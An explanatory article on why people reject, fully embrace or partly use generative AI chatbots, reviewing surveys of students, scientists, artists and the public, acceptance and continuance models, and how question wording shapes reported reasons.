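# Rejecting, embracing or qualifying generative AI: how users' attitudes to continued use divide

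## What the three stances are and how surveys measure them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. Most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, typing a question or an instruction and getting an answer in ordinary prose. ChatGPT came out in 2022. Students now use chatbots to explain lectures and plan essays, and employees use them for emails, reports and computer programs. People who have tried them disagree about whether to keep using them. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which can easily mix up liking a tool, using it, intending to keep using it and thinking it is good for the world.

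A person's stance is their overall position on using generative AI in their own study or work. Rejection means being unwilling to use it, or to keep using it, for any or nearly any task. Endorsement means strongly approving of it, with few reservations, and intending to keep using it widely. A balanced stance means being willing to use it for some tasks or on some conditions but not others. For example, one translator refuses to use a chatbot at work, another uses it on every text, and a third looks up terminology with it but translates every sentence herself. The third has a balanced stance, but she may still have strong views, both against using AI to translate and in favor of using it for terminology.

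Rejection also differs from mere non-use. Plenty of people have not got round to trying a chatbot, and some have never heard of one.

### How common use now is

Almost all British undergraduates now use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the third annual survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. HEPI weighted the answers by characteristics such as gender, type of institution and year of study, and puts the margin of error at about three percentage points. Of the students surveyed, 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 92% in the 2025 survey and 66% in the 2024 survey.

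The 95% figure is based on a broad definition of AI use, which included Google Translate, the writing aid Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube. Only 56% of students ticked generating text with tools such as ChatGPT, down from 64% a year earlier. But when the same survey defined generative AI more strictly, as tools that create content in response to prompts, 94% said they had used it at some time in preparing assessed work. The most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept (61%), and 12% had put AI-written text straight into an assignment. By either measure, the sample includes only about 50 to 65 non-users, too few to say much about. Researchers studying rejection among British students therefore have to look for it mainly among users.

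The United States is quite different. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, and 24% of all adults use them at least daily, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. In October, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) still gave the current level as "about half", based on the February figures. The share was 33% in 2024, but Pew's chart page, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), notes that the question was different then. Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and now asks whether they "ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the new wording should have lowered the figure, and the real rise may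 be a little larger than 16 points.

The same wording groups different kinds of American non-users together. The 51% include people who tried chatbots and stopped (researchers call this discontinuance), people who never started, and the 13% of adults who had heard nothing at all about chatbots and can hardly have a stance on them. Some non-users also read AI-written text. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which is more than the share who use chatbots, so at least one adult in ten reads these summaries without using chatbots.

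### Stance and experience

Researchers can use four kinds of question to measure a person's stance. Attitude questions measure how favourably someone judges the tool; Pew, for instance, asked users how much they enjoy chatbots. Present use is a behaviour, and asking whether and how often someone uses the tool is enough to measure it. Continuance intention is a user's stated intention to keep using a technology they have already tried. The fourth kind of question is about how people expect AI to affect society as a whole, in Pew's case over the next 20 years.

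People often use AI while expecting it to harm society. Among Americans under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to be bad for society, both the highest shares of any age group. Since the two figures add up to 114%, at least 14% of under-30s, give or take sampling error, must do both. This is consistent, just as a person can think that cars have ruined cities and still drive to work. A researcher who treated pessimism about society as rejection would misclassify all of these users.

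People's intention to use a system can also differ from their actual use. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 people for 14 weeks after a one-hour introduction to a computer system. The participants' intentions after that hour correlated only 0.35 with their use of the system at the end, accounting for about an eighth of the variation in use. Intentions stated at the end of the period correlated more strongly with use, at 0.63. Jeyaraj, Dwivedi and Venkatesh, in *Intention in Information Systems Adoption and Use*, also find the later evidence mixed, and warn against the common practice of measuring intention but describing it as behaviour. They distinguish the intention to continue using a system from the intention to adopt it, which only someone who has not yet used it can have.

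Experience does not fix a stance either. The table sets the two against each other, with the nearest figures from Pew's February survey.

| | Leans towards rejection | Leans towards endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not use chatbots** | Has never tried one, or barely, and wants nothing to do with them. 40% of non-users are "not at all likely" to use one in the next 12 months. | Has not started but is keen to. 5% of non-users are extremely or very likely to use one in the next 12 months. |
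| **Uses chatbots** | Uses one, perhaps every day because an employer expects it, and would rather stop. 25% of users enjoy it "not too much" or "not at all". | Uses one for nearly everything and wants to do more. 36% of users enjoy it a great deal or a fair amount. |

The figures use enjoyment as a stand-in for stance, but somebody may find a chatbot tedious and still mean to use it for years. The balanced stance would need its own column between the other two. There are people in all four cells. One student quoted by Stephenson and Armstrong, who said "I'm not using my brain at all," belongs somewhere in the lower left. The cells are far from equally full, and non-users lean heavily towards rejection. Part of that must be a selection effect, since people who dislike chatbots tend not to start using them, or to stop if they do.

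### From first trial to settled habit

Most questionnaires on chatbots are based on two theories from research on office software and online banking. The older is the technology acceptance model, which Davis set out in 1989 in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) summarises it as follows: a person's intention predicts whether they accept a system, and two beliefs determine that intention. The first is perceived usefulness, the degree to which the person thinks the system would "enhance his or her job performance", in Davis's words as quoted in Wikipedia's *Technology acceptance model*. The second is perceived ease of use, the degree to which they think using it would be "free from effort".

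A second-year history student called Marta might hear from her flatmate that a chatbot can shorten a forty-page article to one page. If she thinks this would help her coursework and typing a request looks easy enough, she intends to try it, and according to the model she probably will. The prediction depends on what she believes beforehand, even if either belief is wrong.

The model works least well for people who refuse on principle. Suppose Marta thought the chatbot was useful and easy to use, but also thought it was dishonest to let a machine do her reading. From Davis's two beliefs, we would expect her to start using it, but she would refuse.

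It was also a theory of why people start using a system. People often accept a system and later drop it, and Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, wanted to explain why. He borrowed from consumer research on why customers buy a product again. In his expectation-confirmation model, users form an expectation, use the system and compare the result with what they expected. This comparison affects how satisfied they are, and their satisfaction affects whether they intend to continue.

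Marta expects an accurate summary in under a minute. In her first week she asks for four summaries, and three are good. The fourth credits the historian with a claim that isn't in the article, which she discovers only because her tutor asks her for the page. She finds the summaries as fast as she expected but less accurate, so she has only partial confirmation, Bhattacherjee's term for the match between expectation and performance.

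As a result, her satisfaction, meaning how she feels about the experience she has had, drops. She also expects the chatbot to be less useful from now on, which lowers her satisfaction a little further. Satisfaction and expected usefulness together determine her continuance intention, and satisfaction has the larger effect. Vedadi and Warkentin (2016) repeated the study with users of banking apps in *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*. They explain that satisfaction matters more because people trust what has happened to them more than guesses about the future. The older model leaves out satisfaction because people have no experience to judge before the first use. Ease of use becomes less important once people know their way around a system, according to the review *Expectation Confirmation Theory*.

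In this model, the chatbot's quality matters only relative to what the user hoped for. If Marta had wanted only a rough idea of which articles to read properly, the same four summaries would have satisfied her. A heavily praised tool can therefore lose users who would have stayed if it had been described more modestly.

The review *Expectation Confirmation Theory* criticises the theory for treating expectations as fixed before use, although people revise them as they learn, and for failing to explain users who stay dissatisfied with a product that did better than they expected. Bad experiences also weigh more than good ones, so one invented claim may outweigh three good summaries. Bhattacherjee's own test was a single survey of 122 online-banking customers, who reported their expectations, satisfaction and intentions at the same time, so the data can fit the theory's sequence without showing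 that the steps happened in that order.

The model is also hard to apply to chatbots because it allows for only one intention, and a user's stance may include two. After the bad week, Marta takes a balanced stance. She decides to keep asking for summaries when she is choosing what to read, but never again to rely on one for anything she will cite.

### What a five-point scale can record

Bhattacherjee measured continuance intention with three statements, which Jeyaraj and colleagues reprint. The first is "I intend to continue using _____ rather than discontinue its use", with the name of the system in the blank. In the second, respondents say they intend to keep using the system rather than switch to another tool. The third is "If I could, I would like to discontinue my use of _____."

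Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement. The third is worded in the opposite direction, so researchers reverse its score before averaging. The reversed wording also helps to expose people who tick the same box for every statement. The set works well enough for online banking, but with "ChatGPT" in the blank, the second statement is awkward for anyone with a balanced stance. Marta firmly intends to continue using ChatGPT, and just as firmly intends to use an alternative (the article itself) for half of her work. If she answers the second statement honestly, her average falls and she looks like a user with weak intentions.

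Other questionnaires differ in ways that make their results hard to compare. Some researchers ask about the coming semester, some about the next six months and some about "the future". Vedadi and Warkentin used a seven-point scale with "neutral" at four, but five-point scales are also common. A few researchers have asked respondents to estimate the chances in 100 that they will still be users. Jeyaraj and colleagues object in particular to items such as "I will recommend use of _____ to others", because recommending a system is not the same as intending to use it.

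That objection applies to *ChatGPT in the university classroom* (Valero-Ancco and Lujano-Ortega, 2026), in which 438 education students at a Peruvian university rated twelve statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Three of the statements measured continued use: "I intend to continue using ChatGPT for my studies", one about recommending it to other students, and one about wanting to explore more of its functions. The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group students with similar answers, and labelled the least favourable group "critical or disconnected". That group averaged 3.1 on the intention to continue.

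But 3 is the middle of the scale, so as a group these students neither agreed nor disagreed that they would go on using ChatGPT, and "critical" is a strong word for that. An average of about 3 could mean that nearly everyone ticked 3, or that half ticked 1 and half ticked 5. The second case is unlikely here because cluster analysis groups similar people together, but the analysis can't show what a person means by ticking 3.

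A single five-point item records which way somebody leans and roughly how far, but not the task they had in mind, the conditions they attach or their reasons. It also puts favourable and unfavourable feelings at opposite ends of one scale, as if more of one always meant less of the other. Three people with quite different attitudes may therefore tick the middle box when asked whether they approve of using chatbots at work. Marta ticks it because she approves of some uses and disapproves of others, which averages out to 3. A programmer ticks it because she is ambivalent. She feels strongly both ways about the same task, since she is delighted with the speed and frightened for her own skills. A clerk who has no feelings on the matter ticks it out of indifference.

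Separate questions would distinguish the programmer from the clerk. If each rated their positive and negative feelings separately from 0 to 4, the programmer would give 4 and 4, and the clerk 0 and 0. The single scale could show only the difference between the two ratings, which is zero for both people. For Marta, a list of tasks to accept or refuse one by one would work even better.

Some surveys lose even more detail when they report their results. Stephenson and Armstrong reported 24% of students as "Neutral / Don't know" on whether universities should provide AI tools, which combines students who have no opinion with those in the middle. Pew kept these groups separate when it asked about AI's effect on society, with 31% of adults expecting it to be equally positive and negative and 13% not sure. Even so, people who expect great benefits and great harm have to choose the same answer to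 Pew's question as people who expect a little of each.

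## Why some people reject generative AI

A low score on a questionnaire shows that someone rejects generative AI, but not why. To find out, researchers have interviewed people who refuse it, asked them open-ended survey questions, or had them choose from a list of reasons. People explain their reasons most fully in their own words, and most of these accounts come from three studies.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) questioned 868 scientists who write computer programs for their research, nearly all in the United States, in summer 2025. It asked those who had never programmed with AI, or had tried it and given up, why, and 210 wrote an answer. *Opting Out of AI* (Shata, 2025) surveyed 294 academics in the social sciences and humanities at two American public universities in 2024, 33.6% of whom did not use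 generative AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for about an hour each in spring 2024. The researchers had advertised for people with positive or negative attitudes, but nine of the 15 disliked generative AI and only two liked it. These samples show how people who refuse AI argue, but not how common each reason is among people in general.

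### Errors, skill and authorship

Of the 210 answers that O'Brien and colleagues collected from scientists who had tried AI and dropped it, 40 mentioned inaccuracy and 41 mentioned that AI saved no time or wasted it. One scientist had "wasted hours" on code in which ChatGPT had called a function that didn't exist. People who can already do a task may take longer to check an unreliable draft than to write a good one themselves. This objection weakens as the tools improve, though.

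Other scientists would refuse even a tool that never made mistakes. Worries about self-reliance appeared in 45 answers. "I will not learn it well if the answer is generated for me," one scientist wrote. A correct program doesn't resolve this worry, because the scientist still hasn't learned to write it. Better tools may even make the problem worse, since people have less reason to read code that works. In nine answers, scientists said they enjoyed programming and didn't want to hand it over.

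Some of the academics in Shata's study were more concerned with authorship. One wrote, "When I put my name on something, it is my own." Another wrote that AI "challenges most of the meaningfulness I get from the job". A blogger gives a similar reason in *Note on “AI”*, writing that the purpose of a personal website is "to connect, as a human, to other humans". One of the artists, who crochets presents for his friends, said that he liked "the humanity part" of art.

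The worry about skills is partly a prediction that research on learning could disprove, but research can do much less to change the mind of a historian who wants her books to be her own work.

Concern about originality also separates users from non-users more sharply than concern about accuracy does. Shata asked academics who did and did not use AI how much various problems with it concerned them. Accuracy was a major concern for 58% of the non-users and 61% of the users, whereas lack of originality was a major concern for 73% of the non-users but only 43% of the users. The users evidently thought they could tolerate the errors, since they used AI despite worrying about its accuracy.

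Shata reports that users were more concerned overall than non-users, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.77 respectively. This looks like a misreading of the scale. The percentages for the separate problems produce exactly these averages if "major concern" is scored as 1 and "not a concern" as 4, so a higher average means less concern. On that scoring, non-users were more concerned, as Shata had predicted.

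### Consent, jobs and the environment

Companies train generative AI on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it copied from the web without the makers' permission. The artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed called this "stealing" and "theft". One now shares their art only in person because they don't trust companies to respect opt-out requests.

Another artist compared generative AI to tracing. Fan artists may draw over a template published for that purpose, but not over a finished drawing without its maker's consent. For this artist, AI trained on work that people had offered would be like the template. On this view, the problem is how a company got its data, which the company could fix. A third artist agreed that consent would make AI "a lot more ethical", but still feared that people would use the results to insult others.

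People can refuse AI for this reason without believing that their own use would hurt anybody. One artist felt guilty for once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept. The request took no work away from an artist, but she called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values". She said other people's private use was "fine, perhaps", and objected much more to anyone who made a profit from AI or used it to take away somebody's job.

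Only one of the 15 artists lived mainly from their art, but most worried about those who do. One expected managers to cut a deadline from a week to two days because they had supplied a new tool. Several blamed capitalism more than the software. Among Shata's academics, only 14% of the non-users and 8% of the users had major concerns about their own jobs. One academic objected to the treatment of the underpaid workers who read disturbing material so that ChatGPT won't repeat it.

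The scientists raised ethical objections in 45 of the 210 answers, as often as they raised self-reliance, and 25 of those 45 answers mentioned the environment. One scientist wrote that the environmental and social damage wasn't worth "the small amount of time they would save me". That scientist might decide differently if AI saved more time or did less damage. Another would use AI only "if I am desperate". Almost as many answers, 24, criticised the companies or how they make their products. A more efficient model from the same firms may not win over scientists who distrust the industry in general.

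Even people who share these objections disagree about whether refusing does any good. In *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), a blogger who calls the people behind the AI boom "repugnant" considers refusing to use AI and telling others to do the same, but rejects this as "righteous but ineffective" because people are no more likely to give up AI than to stop smoking all at once.

Another blogger effectively replies in *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026). So many of the blogger's peers talk about using AI that it has come to seem useful to everyone, and the blogger writes, "I do not want to contribute to this mass effect." Even a scrupulous user can't ensure that people who follow their example will be scrupulous too. One person's refusal does almost nothing to stop AI, but it can succeed as a way to avoid taking part or adding to the pressure on colleagues, whatever everyone else does.

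An article from NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, recommends "making 'no' a viable option" rather than a ban. Its author compares this to travellers' option to decline facial recognition checks at American airports, which the author does every time to keep up the habit of refusing.

### No need, or no idea how

Many people who don't use generative AI say they aren't interested in it or don't need it. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who never use chatbots to rate five possible reasons as major, minor or not a reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45%, not knowing how to use them for 29%, and fear of other people's judgement for 3%. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports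 that 64% of people in the European Union who hadn't used generative AI in the previous three months gave lack of need as their main reason.

"Not interested" can mean that someone disapproves of generative AI or that they have never thought about it, and only the first is rejection. The scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study were more specific. In 42 answers they described programming work too small or too familiar to need help ("I don't write enough for it to be worth my time"), and in 21 they were content with tools they already had. The technology acceptance model fits these people well. They would presumably start using generative AI if their work changed, whereas a scientist who objects to the industry would not.

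Other people might like to use AI but can't, or believe they can't. The best evidence for telling them apart from people who refuse is in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults online between May and August 2025, and 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. Of these, 222 (59.5%) had deliberately stayed away because they preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. The other 151 (40.5%) faced knowledge barriers, either not knowing that chatbots existed or not being able to use them.

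The researchers also asked non-users what would have to change before they started using chatbots. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, but 70.2% of those with knowledge barriers wanted help with understanding and using chatbots. Only 12.6% of them had no interest in ever using one, compared with 31.9% of the deliberate non-users. Training might therefore turn many people with knowledge barriers into users, but it would do little to persuade the deliberate non-users.

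Not all deliberate non-users were refusers. About 71 of them (31.9%, or 19% of all non-users) ruled out future use altogether. The rest did not, so many of them were closer to "not unless" or "not yet" than to "never".

Savoldi and colleagues distributed their survey through newspapers, social media and messaging apps, and anyone could take part. As a result, 69% of respondents were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italians, so knowledge barriers are probably more common in Italy than in the sample. The two kinds of non-user also overlap, because people who dislike the idea of chatbots seldom learn how they work. One academic in Shata's study reported being "busy enough without one more thing to learn", which could mean that they lacked time, lacked interest or were politely refusing.

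In *Understanding higher education students' reluctance to adopt GenAI in learning*, Prohorovs, Užule and Tsaryk (2026) surveyed 945 students online at three universities in Latvia and Ukraine. Of these, 208 (22%) did not use generative AI in their studies. Among these non-users, 46.9% did not believe that it was effective, more than the 26.5% who lacked information about it or the 19.7% who did not know how to use it.

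The researchers collected these answers between October 2023 and May 2024, when chatbots were much weaker. Only about 2% of students at the Latvian universities and 6% at the Ukrainian one replied. The 46.9% therefore reflects early doubts among volunteers and is weak evidence of what students in either country think now.

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) covers 38 software engineers who did not use generative AI in their work. About 23% said they lacked the skills or time, 21% said they had no need of it, and 19% said it wasn't good enough. Privacy and ethics, copyright, and the loss of human skills each accounted for less than 10%. With only 38 people, one more answer would shift a figure by nearly three points, so the order of the top reasons means little.

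Confidence with technology in general also matters, at least among Shata's academics. Non-users were slightly less comfortable with technology than users (3.66 out of 5 against 3.92). Non-users who were more comfortable with it were also more likely to intend to start using AI, but concern about AI did not clearly predict non-users' intentions. General computer training might therefore do more than reassurance about the risks to get university staff using AI, though a single survey can't show that training would have this effect.

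### What puts students off

Few British students refuse AI outright. Only 6% of those Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed for HEPI said they had no interest in using AI tools for their studies. But most have reservations. HEPI gave the students a list of reasons that might make them less likely to use AI for their studies, and just 5% ticked the box for being fully comfortable with it. The table shows how responses for ten of the reasons changed between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

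| Reason for being less likely to use AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The university might accuse me of cheating | 53% | 42% |
| False results | 51% | 35% |
| Biased results | 37% | 32% |
| Environmental impact | 15% | 23% |
| My university discourages or bans AI | 31% | 21% |
| I learn more without AI | 18% | 20% |
| Unfair to students who don't use it | 21% | 19% |
| Too little protection for my data | 23% | 18% |
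| Cost | 20% | 17% |
| Companies trained AI without authors' consent | 16% | 15% |

Given the surveys' margins of error, changes of less than about four points could be due to chance. The three reasons that declined most were false results, cheating accusations and university bans. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that more universities now accept AI, which would explain why fewer students cited bans and perhaps partly why fewer feared accusations. Students may also have found that AI makes fewer mistakes than before, or got used to the mistakes. The environment was the only reason that clearly became more common. Almost all of these students use AI, so most of the 23% who worry about the environment use it anyway, though perhaps less often than they otherwise would.

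HEPI also asked students how AI had affected their experience of university. Almost half (49%) said it had made things better, 35% noticed no significant effect and 16% said it had made things worse. Several of the unhappy students said they were afraid of false accusations, including one who worried constantly about AI detection software despite never having used AI to write an assignment. Another avoided certain words in essays in case they looked like a chatbot's. Refusing to use AI doesn't protect students from this fear and may make them angrier about it.

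A few students wrote about fairness. One complained that classmates who used AI in their essays were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". This student objects to how other people's use of AI affects marks. Giving up AI personally does not solve that problem and makes the student's own position worse.

Other comments came from people who clearly do use generative AI. "My grades have dropped because AI is mitigating my ability to think critically," wrote one student. Another had stopped going to the library and talking to people about research, and felt less independent and less sociable as a result. Some complained that their universities had responded to AI by making exams and assignments harder. A student of concept art, who designs characters and scenery for games and films, saw AI as a threat to their future career. Only some of these complaints are reasons not to use AI.

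### The comparison with veganism

On the standard account of how a new technology spreads, enthusiasts adopt it first, most people follow, and sceptics come last. *‘AI Veganism’*, an essay that Georgia Tech republished from *The Conversation* in August 2025, questions whether AI will follow this pattern. It compares people who abstain from AI to vegans, whose reasons for avoiding animal products don't fade as they get used to seeing other people eat them.

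The essay draws three parallels between veganism and avoiding AI. Many vegans object to the treatment of animals, and some people avoid AI because of the treatment of the writers and artists whose work went into it. Vegans worry about the environmental damage from farming, and people who avoid AI worry about its use of electricity and water. Some vegans also avoid animal products for their health, and some people avoid AI because they fear that relying on it makes people think less, a reason some Cambridge University students gave in a 2025 survey. The essay also points out that many people who avoid AI are students, who are normally among the first to take up new technology.

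HEPI's two student surveys fit the comparison with veganism better than the ordinary account, although two surveys a year apart are limited evidence. If the ordinary account were right, every objection should weaken as students get used to AI. If the comparison with veganism is right, practical objections should weaken while moral ones hold steady. Between the surveys, concern about false results fell by 16 points, concern about authors' consent hardly changed and concern about the environment rose. The comparison has limits, however, because most of the students with moral objections still used AI, like people who feel bad about factory farming but eat chicken.

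The comparison with veganism doesn't fit everyone who avoids AI. Many people avoid chatbots because they think them useless or don't know how to use them, but few people become vegans because they think meat is useless or don't know how to cook it. The health parallel is also weaker than the other two, because someone who avoids AI to protect their own thinking may well start using it if research shows that the fear is groundless.

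Avoiding AI is also harder than avoiding animal products. Vegans can check the label on a packet, but search engines show AI summaries above the results even when users haven't asked for them. Three of the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed wished that social media sites would label AI-generated images. The essay puts the share of Americans who are vegan at 4% at most, and suggests that a group of about that size can still support its own restaurants and brands. Companies might one day advertise products as made without AI, much as they advertise vegan products now.

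### How the question changes the answer

Surveys differ widely on why people avoid AI, partly because researchers ask in different ways. Pew Research Center warns in its guide to writing questions that the choice, number and order of options on a list can affect the answers. In a poll after the 2008 presidential election, it found that people chose issues from a list more often than they mentioned the same issues unprompted.

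*Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) reports a survey of 101 American adults who hadn't used a chatbot in the past week. Inflection AI, a chatbot company with an interest in the result, ran the survey and first asked people to explain in their own words why they hadn't. By far the most common answer was that they had no use for one, and barely 7% mentioned the environment. On a later screen, the same people could tick as many reasons as they liked from a list of 25. They ticked 6.2 on average, and 62% ticked the environment, more than any other reason. About half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had mentioned before.

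Kaye concludes that citing the environment is a respectable way to express a vaguer distrust of AI companies. This is possible, but the survey can't show it. The open question asked whether the past week had been an exception, a deliberate decision or just a case of not having tried, so people would tend to talk about what they needed that week. The list gave them general objections to AI to agree with, so the two questions differed in subject as well as format.

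People can also hold a reason without mentioning it. Suppose a retired bookkeeper has no letters to write and also thinks that data centres waste water. Asked why she didn't use a chatbot last week, she says she had nothing to use it for, because that is reason enough. Given a list of reasons that includes the environment, she honestly ticks that one. If her daughter asked her to start writing a newsletter for the allotment society, she might then avoid chatbots mainly because of her concern about water.

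O'Brien and colleagues' survey provides an academic check on Inflection AI's result, because the 210 scientists also answered an open question. Lack of need appeared in 20% of their answers, slightly behind ethics and self-reliance at 21% each, and 12% of the scientists mentioned the environment unprompted. An open question can therefore draw out moral reasons if respondents have them in mind. The scientists were highly educated and were writing about a skill they had worked to acquire, whereas Inflection AI surveyed adults in general, so the difference between the two results may come from the people as much as the questions.

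The results also depend on how many reasons people can give. Eurostat's data has only five categories: no need; not knowing that the tools exist; not knowing how to use them; concerns about privacy, security or safety; and "other". When Eurostat reports people's main reason, privacy and security account for 7%. Spain's statistics office, INE (2025), used the same five categories in a survey of about 27,000 homes but let people give several reasons, and 43.8% of non-users were concerned about privacy, security or protection. Spaniards may be more worried than other Europeans, but a gap that wide must come largely from the difference in counting. For most people, privacy is a real objection but not the main one.

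The table shows how much the results depend on the question.

| Survey | How people could answer | No need or interest | Privacy | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU | One main reason | 64% | 7% | Not an option |
| INE, Spain | Several reasons | 67% | 44% | Not an option |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | Rate five reasons (share answering "major") | 60% | 54% | Not an option |
| Kaye, US | In their own words | Most common answer | Almost nobody | 7% |
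| Kaye, US | Tick any of 25 reasons | Not near the top | About half | 62% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, US scientists | In their own words | 20% | 5% | 12% |

The three largest surveys did not offer the environment, authors' consent or the loss of one's own skills as an answer, so they can't show that these reasons are rare. In the Spanish survey, 27.8% of non-users gave "other reasons", some of which may well have been moral.

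People's reasons for rejecting AI can also be tested by asking what would make them start using it. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) reports on people who avoided chatbots when learning something new. Unreliable facts were the most common objection, chosen by 52 people, ahead of ethics (25) and privacy (19). But only 35 people said that better accuracy might encourage them to use chatbots for learning, so at least 17 of those who objected to unreliable facts did not say this.

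## Why some users want to keep using it without reservation

Some users share few of these objections and want to use generative AI almost wherever it helps. They mostly cite what it has already done for them. Stephenson and Armstrong asked British undergraduates what made them more likely to use AI for their studies, and let them choose several reasons. The most common were better work (47%), saving time (45%) and instant support (38%), followed by personalised support (31%), a wider range of learning material (29%), the chance to improve their AI skills (29%) and help outside normal study hours (28%). Only 14% chose encouragement from their university, and 14% chose other students' use of AI.

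### The case in users' own words

Many of the students who said AI had improved their time at university wrote about finally understanding something. One said it had "helped me understand concepts that I didn't understand beforehand". A chatbot will explain an idea again late at night with a different example, while a lecturer usually explains it once, in one way, to a whole room. Another student liked being able to ask questions "without judgement" and "as many times as I want without being turned away". Without a chatbot, students too embarrassed to ask a tutor the same thing a third time might get no help.

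Students also described how they used the time they saved. One used AI to summarise dense readings and draft outlines, which saved "hours of tedious work" and left more time for critical analysis. The student claims to think more as a result, which directly answers the complaint that AI does people's thinking for them. Others spent the time with friends or on hobbies.

People who use generative AI at work often tolerate a lot of bad output. Wolf and Maier (2024), in *ChatGPT usage in everyday life*, interviewed 15 graduates in Germany, nine of whom used ChatGPT for help with programming. One had to write JavaScript, which they had never learned, and found ChatGPT "a great help". Another asked for 20 ideas at a time, knowing that "19 are crap, but there might be one" to build on. One good idea in 20 is enough if the other 19 take a few seconds to reject, but that rate would be terrible for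 a list of references, where each item takes minutes to check.

Another reason to keep using generative AI is to build skills that employers may want. In the HEPI survey, 68% of students agreed that people need to be able to use generative AI effectively to thrive in today's world. Students with paid jobs seem to feel this need more. Whatever hours they worked, at least 23% of them gave improving their AI skills as a reason to use it, compared with 19% of students without a job.

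Fewer students (19%) ticked that they learn more with AI, about the same as the 20% who ticked that they learn more without it. The share who ticked that AI saves time was down from 51% a year earlier, and Stephenson and Armstrong suggest students may be growing more sceptical as they get to know the tools.

Unreserved users are rare among these students by two different measures. Although 49% said AI had made their experience better, most of them said "somewhat", and only 9% of all students said "significantly". Just 8% mostly use generative AI and rarely turn to textbooks, lecture notes or other traditional sources.

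### How a model of continued use works

To find out which beliefs go with wanting to keep using generative AI, researchers mostly use structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several relationships between questionnaire scores at once. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* (Hu, 2026), for example, applies it to a survey of 450 students in mainland China, where ChatGPT is not officially available. All of them had already used ChatGPT through a virtual private network or a relay service.

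The students rated 41 statements, which formed five scales. The last column shows how strongly each belief was directly linked to continued use in Hu's model.

| Scale | Example of a statement | Direct link to continued use |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | "I am willing to rely on ChatGPT's responses when completing academic tasks" | 0.31 |
| Academic self-efficacy (confidence in one's studies) | "I am confident I can complete my academic work to a high standard" | 0.28 |
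| AI literacy | "I can assess the trustworthiness of the information ChatGPT provides" | 0.16 |
| AI anxiety | "I feel anxious when I have to rely on AI tools" | None in the model |
| Continued use (the outcome) | "I intend to use ChatGPT regularly in my studies" | |

Hu first checked that answers to the statements on each scale rose and fell together, as they should if they measure the same thing. Hu then decided which scales might influence which others and estimated a path coefficient for each link. A path coefficient is the difference in one score that goes with a difference in another when the other beliefs in the model stay the same.

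If two students have equal AI literacy and equal confidence in their studies, but one trusts ChatGPT more by one standard deviation, the coefficient of 0.31 means that student should score 0.31 standard deviations higher on continued use. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and for trust it is about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. The difference in continued use is just under 0.3 points out of seven, so even trust, the most important belief in the model, makes a modest difference.

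Beliefs can also be linked to continued use indirectly. Students who knew more about AI trusted it more (0.50), and those who trusted it more were more likely to continue using ChatGPT (0.31). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.16, as large as the direct link between AI literacy and continued use. Together, the indirect links through trust and confidence make up nearly two thirds of the total link in this model.

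Finally, R² is the share of the differences in students' intention to continue that the model accounts for. It would be 100% if the other scores predicted each student's intention exactly, and zero if they didn't help at all. Hu's R² was 40%. The other 60% depends on things the model leaves out, which might include how useful students find ChatGPT and what their friends do.

Hu assumed that trust in ChatGPT gives students more confidence in their studies, but confident students might instead be more willing to trust a new tool. The model fitted the data almost as well when Hu reversed the order, so an R² of 40% doesn't show that the original order was right. The students had also gone to the trouble of getting round a restriction, so they were probably keener than most to begin with.

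### What encourages users and what puts them off

Other researchers find that usefulness matters most. Jia, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers' continuance*, surveyed 437 teachers to test the expectation-confirmation model, in which people compare a tool with what they expected. Usefulness had a direct link of 0.41 to the intention to continue, and satisfaction had a link of 0.36. Teachers were also more satisfied with useful tools, which brings the total for usefulness to about 0.58. Bhattacherjee had found that satisfaction mattered more among online-banking customers. Teachers may care less about enjoying a chatbot if it helps them plan lessons.

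*Psychological drivers and barriers affecting students' sustained usage intention of AIGC tools* similarly reports that students' intention to keep using these tools depended more on finding information and getting practical benefits than on enjoyment.

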